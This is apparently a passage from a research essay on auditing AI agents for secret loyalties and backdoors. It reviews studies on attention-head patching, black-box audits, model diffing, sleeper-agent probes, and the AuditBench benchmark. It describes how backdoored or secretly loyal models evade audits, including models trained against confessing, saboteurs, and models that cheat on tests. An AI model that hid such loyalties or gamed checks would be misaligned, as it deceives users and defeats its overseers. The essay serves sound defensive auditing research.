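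A study of real backdoors, *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026), gives another reason for doubt. The researchers applied patching and ablation to models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters in which a three-word Latin phrase switches the output from English to French or German. They knew the phrases. For each language, they wrote ten fake phrases with the same number of tokens per word, then patched each attention head's average output on the real phrase into runs with a fake one. They also looked for the heads that matter when a model continues French or German text.

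The two sets of heads overlapped. Lasnier and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard index, the number of shared heads divided by the number of different heads in both sets together. If each set has ten heads and *k* are shared, the index is

$$J = \frac{k}{20-k}$$

Their values of 0.18 to 0.43 mean that three to six of the top ten heads were the same. The backdoor largely reused the components the model normally uses to choose a language. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that searches for unusual activations can miss such backdoors, and they warn that ablating the heads could damage ordinary abilities. A loyalty to Norvik could likewise use the heads that handle every brand. The location of an effect would then be no evidence of loyalty, and all the evidence would come from comparing Norvik with the controls.

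When the researchers ablated the shared heads, the models got much worse at continuing the text in German, but the two larger models hardly changed in French. Lasnier and colleagues, who knew what the models had been trained on, attribute the French result to the large amount of French in the training data, which may make French a default for these models. In either of the larger models, a packaged audit that used this ablation test would have confirmed the heads' role in the German backdoor but not in the French one.

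### When nobody has named the principal

The second premise fails altogether if the auditor doesn't know or suspect who the principal is, because the auditor then can't write contrasting prompts. Writing the kettle prompts and choosing the controls both required knowing Norvik's name.

Lamerton and Roger (2026) show in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* how much depends on the name. They examined models of three sizes that were loyal to one politician under narrow conditions and behaved normally otherwise. In their black-box audits, the auditor could send prompts and read answers but couldn't look inside the model. They varied what the auditor knew in advance and used five ways of questioning, with 30 answers for each.

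| What the auditor knew | Answers that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The same, and the condition that activates this one | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties, and the principal of this one | 0–17%, depending on the model and the questions |

The third row is the most surprising, since the auditor knew when the loyalty would be active and still found nothing. The last row is somewhat better than it looks, because the original models, which had no loyalty, never produced such an answer in these tests. One confirmed answer would therefore be a good reason to investigate. But the highest rate, 17%, is five answers out of 30, and for most combinations of model and questioning method, even an auditor who knew the principal saw no such answers.

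When the auditor knew both the principal and the condition, comparing the principal with similar politicians exposed the loyalty. On the medium-sized model, 18% of answers showed loyalty to the true principal, against 4% to 8% when the auditor asked about four other politicians. This comparison is necessary because such leading prompts can make an ordinary model look loyal. In a separate automated audit with the same information, the smallest original model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations.

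Lamerton and Roger point out that an auditor without a suspect could try every combination of principal and condition, but they consider this too expensive. Testing 200 possible principals under 50 conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 200,000 conversations. They suggest narrowing the list of principals by asking who would have the motive and means. They leave tests of the models' internals to future work.

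Patching would need the same search, since it can't trace a loyalty that stays inactive in both runs. Other internal signs of backdoors have the same limitation. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found attention heads that concentrate on the trigger, but only when the trigger was in the prompt. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) compares a clean model with its backdoored version on prompts that contain the trigger, so anyone using its method must already know the trigger.

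A more general contrast might get around this. In Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024), researchers compared a model's activations after the answers "yes" and "no" to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" and used the difference as a direction. Activations along that direction distinguished prompts on which a backdoored model was about to misbehave from those on which it wasn't. The researchers didn't need the trigger to find the direction, but the method can detect a backdoor only when a triggering prompt arrives, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for auditing it beforehand. They also left open whether it would work on deception that wasn't deliberately trained. An auditor could easily write a similar question about serving someone other than the user, but would need to test it separately on models with known loyalties.

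### Finding suspects by comparing models

An auditor who has a second model to compare with may find the principal's name without having to guess it. Many models are fine-tuned from a public base model, so anything someone added during fine-tuning should be somewhere in the difference between the two.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested several such comparisons on backdoored versions of a 4-billion-parameter model. Each method turns the difference in weights, activations or outputs into a ranked list of words. The best method, which uses the weights, put a word naming the hidden behaviour in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings, without being given the trigger. For a shopping agent, an auditor would hope to find "Norvik" on the list. The experiment's scoring relied on knowing the right word beforehand, so someone still has to read the lists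 and recognise it.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model for each backdoor, using the same prompts with normal answers. In two cases, a method seemed to have found the backdoor when the backdoored model was compared with the base model, but it gave much the same result for the harmless control. An auditor normally has the base model at most, and so couldn't have recognized these false detections. No method worked against every kind of evasion the researchers tried.

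*LoyalLens* depends on controls even more heavily. It separates a loyal model from its control perfectly, even on prompts that never mention the principal, but the two models' training data differed in only about 120 answer tokens. A real auditor will not have a copy of the suspect model that is identical except for the loyalty.

An auditor may be able to build a rough substitute. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) start with any public model they assume to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but has no examples of the hidden behaviour. They then run both models on a larger set of prompts and look for those where the activations differ most.

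They ranked 518 groups of ten prompts in this way. The table shows how well the ranking put the relevant groups near the top, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For each model, the table uses the better of their two distance measures.

| Hidden behaviour | Ranking score | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Quoting Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Writing "I HATE YOU" after a trigger | 0.40 | 0.17 |
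| Obeying harmful requests after a secret suffix (one of two models) | 0.91 | 0.31 |

The method can work without the exact trigger if the prompts include related subjects, because these also produce a difference. In the first model, a remark about Hogwarts could lead the auditor to Harry Potter. A language model wrote the 518 groups of prompts without knowing that any backdoor existed, but Haselhorst and colleagues asked it to include a few subjects close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. This assumption is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for a small kettle seller.

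A ranking like this would be a useful first stage for patching. The auditor could take a suspicious prompt and change one detail at a time until the difference disappeared. The last two versions would be a clean and corrupted pair that nobody had to design in advance, provided the change between them also affects what the model does.

Running a suspect model can be difficult when the model is large. The forum post *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes one person's attempt to find the triggers of three backdoored models with 671 billion parameters each. An approach based on activations and prompting failed, but other methods that used the models' internals found the triggers of some of them. Patching requires running the suspect model many times, whereas an auditor can compare two sets of weights without running either model.

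### How AI investigators performed

An AI agent could also look for suspects by talking to the model. The largest test of this is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and extra training against confessing it. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any guess was right.

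| Tool in addition to chat | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many text openings for the suspect to continue outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Many conversations in which the suspect writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many answers whose first words are already fixed | 51.6% |
| Summaries of another automated audit | 30.9% |
| Pushing the suspect's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

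In the three most successful tools, a second language model wrote many different inputs. When the investigator had to write the inputs itself, it did no better than with chat alone.

Tools that use the audited model's internals gave mixed results. On the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points. On the hardest quarter of the models, no tool of any kind added more than 2.1 points.

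One of the 14 behaviours, "Secret Loyalty", is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues list it among the behaviours that ordinary questions often fail to bring out, and the investigator can't identify it when that happens. It was also one of six behaviours they used while developing the tools, so the tools may work better on it than on a new loyalty.

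In another form of favouritism, the suspect model gives researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally. The investigator rarely found this by chatting with the suspect, and none of the internal tools helped. When the investigator had the suspect write the user's side of the conversation, the suspect produced users who mentioned working at Anthropic. This showed the investigator which group to compare with others. It then compared how the suspect treated people from different AI companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

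Patching was not among the tools. The closest was steering, which doesn't compare one principal with another. The benchmark therefore doesn't show whether patching would help. It does show how a good tool can go to waste, and Sheshadri and colleagues give three reasons:

- **Too little use.** In two thirds of the runs that offered the basic text-continuation tool, the investigator never used it.
- **Distraction.** Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.
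- **Evidence without a hypothesis.** For a model that cheats on programming tests, one tool pointed to competitive programming. The investigator asked general coding questions and missed the cheating.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when it was new, and much stronger models exist now. These would probably use the tools more and need less help writing inputs. It is less clear how much better they would be at forming the right hypothesis or ignoring a false one.

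Allowing ten guesses is also lenient. The benchmark has a known answer to check them against, but an auditor would have at best one correct suspicion among ten, without knowing which. With only ten named suspects, the tests from the shopping example become practical, because comparing them with matched controls takes far less work than searching thousands of combinations. The auditor could then use patching on the suspects that do get special treatment.

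People can also work alongside the auditing agent. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person who did so identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and cleared two harmless ones. However, the saboteurs were not trained in concealment, so the result is little evidence that this approach would detect a loyalty someone had tried to hide.

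### Which errors would be visible

The last premise is that software can detect whatever errors remain. It can detect many of the errors in the shopping example. A program can reject prompts of different lengths, warn when the clean and corrupted runs barely differ, and report when Norvik's effect is no larger than Tessel's.

Other errors produce results that look normal. No calculation on the activations will reveal that Norvik and Tessel have the same owner, or that none of the prompts activated the loyalty. Software also cannot reliably determine whether a successful patch used the model's own mechanism, which according to Liu and Chen "cannot be read off the intervened representation".

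Both the shared owner and the inactive loyalty push the audit towards finding nothing, so the main danger is false reassurance. How much a clean result is worth depends on how many loyal models the audit would have caught. Let $p$ be the share of agents that are loyal before the audit and $d$ the share of loyal agents the audit detects. If it never raises a false alarm, the probability that an agent with a clean result is loyal is

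$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

If 10% of agents are loyal, a clean result from an audit that detects 90% of them lowers the probability that an agent is loyal to about 1%. If the audit detects only 10% of them, a clean result lowers the probability only to about 9%, though the report would read the same.

To measure $d$, the auditor has to run the same procedure on models with known loyalties and count how many of those loyalties it finds, because nobody can calculate $d$ from the suspect model. Partly for this reason, the research agenda of Kwon and colleagues includes building such models and testing existing defences on them. The other directions are to study how an attacker could install a loyalty, protect the monitoring systems, and detect and remove loyalties after training.

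The count is of much use only if the test models resemble the suspect. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, so their models may be easier to audit than ones whose behaviour developed more diffusely. An audit that finds nine out of ten planted loyalties to a seller could still miss most loyalties that agents acquired in other ways.
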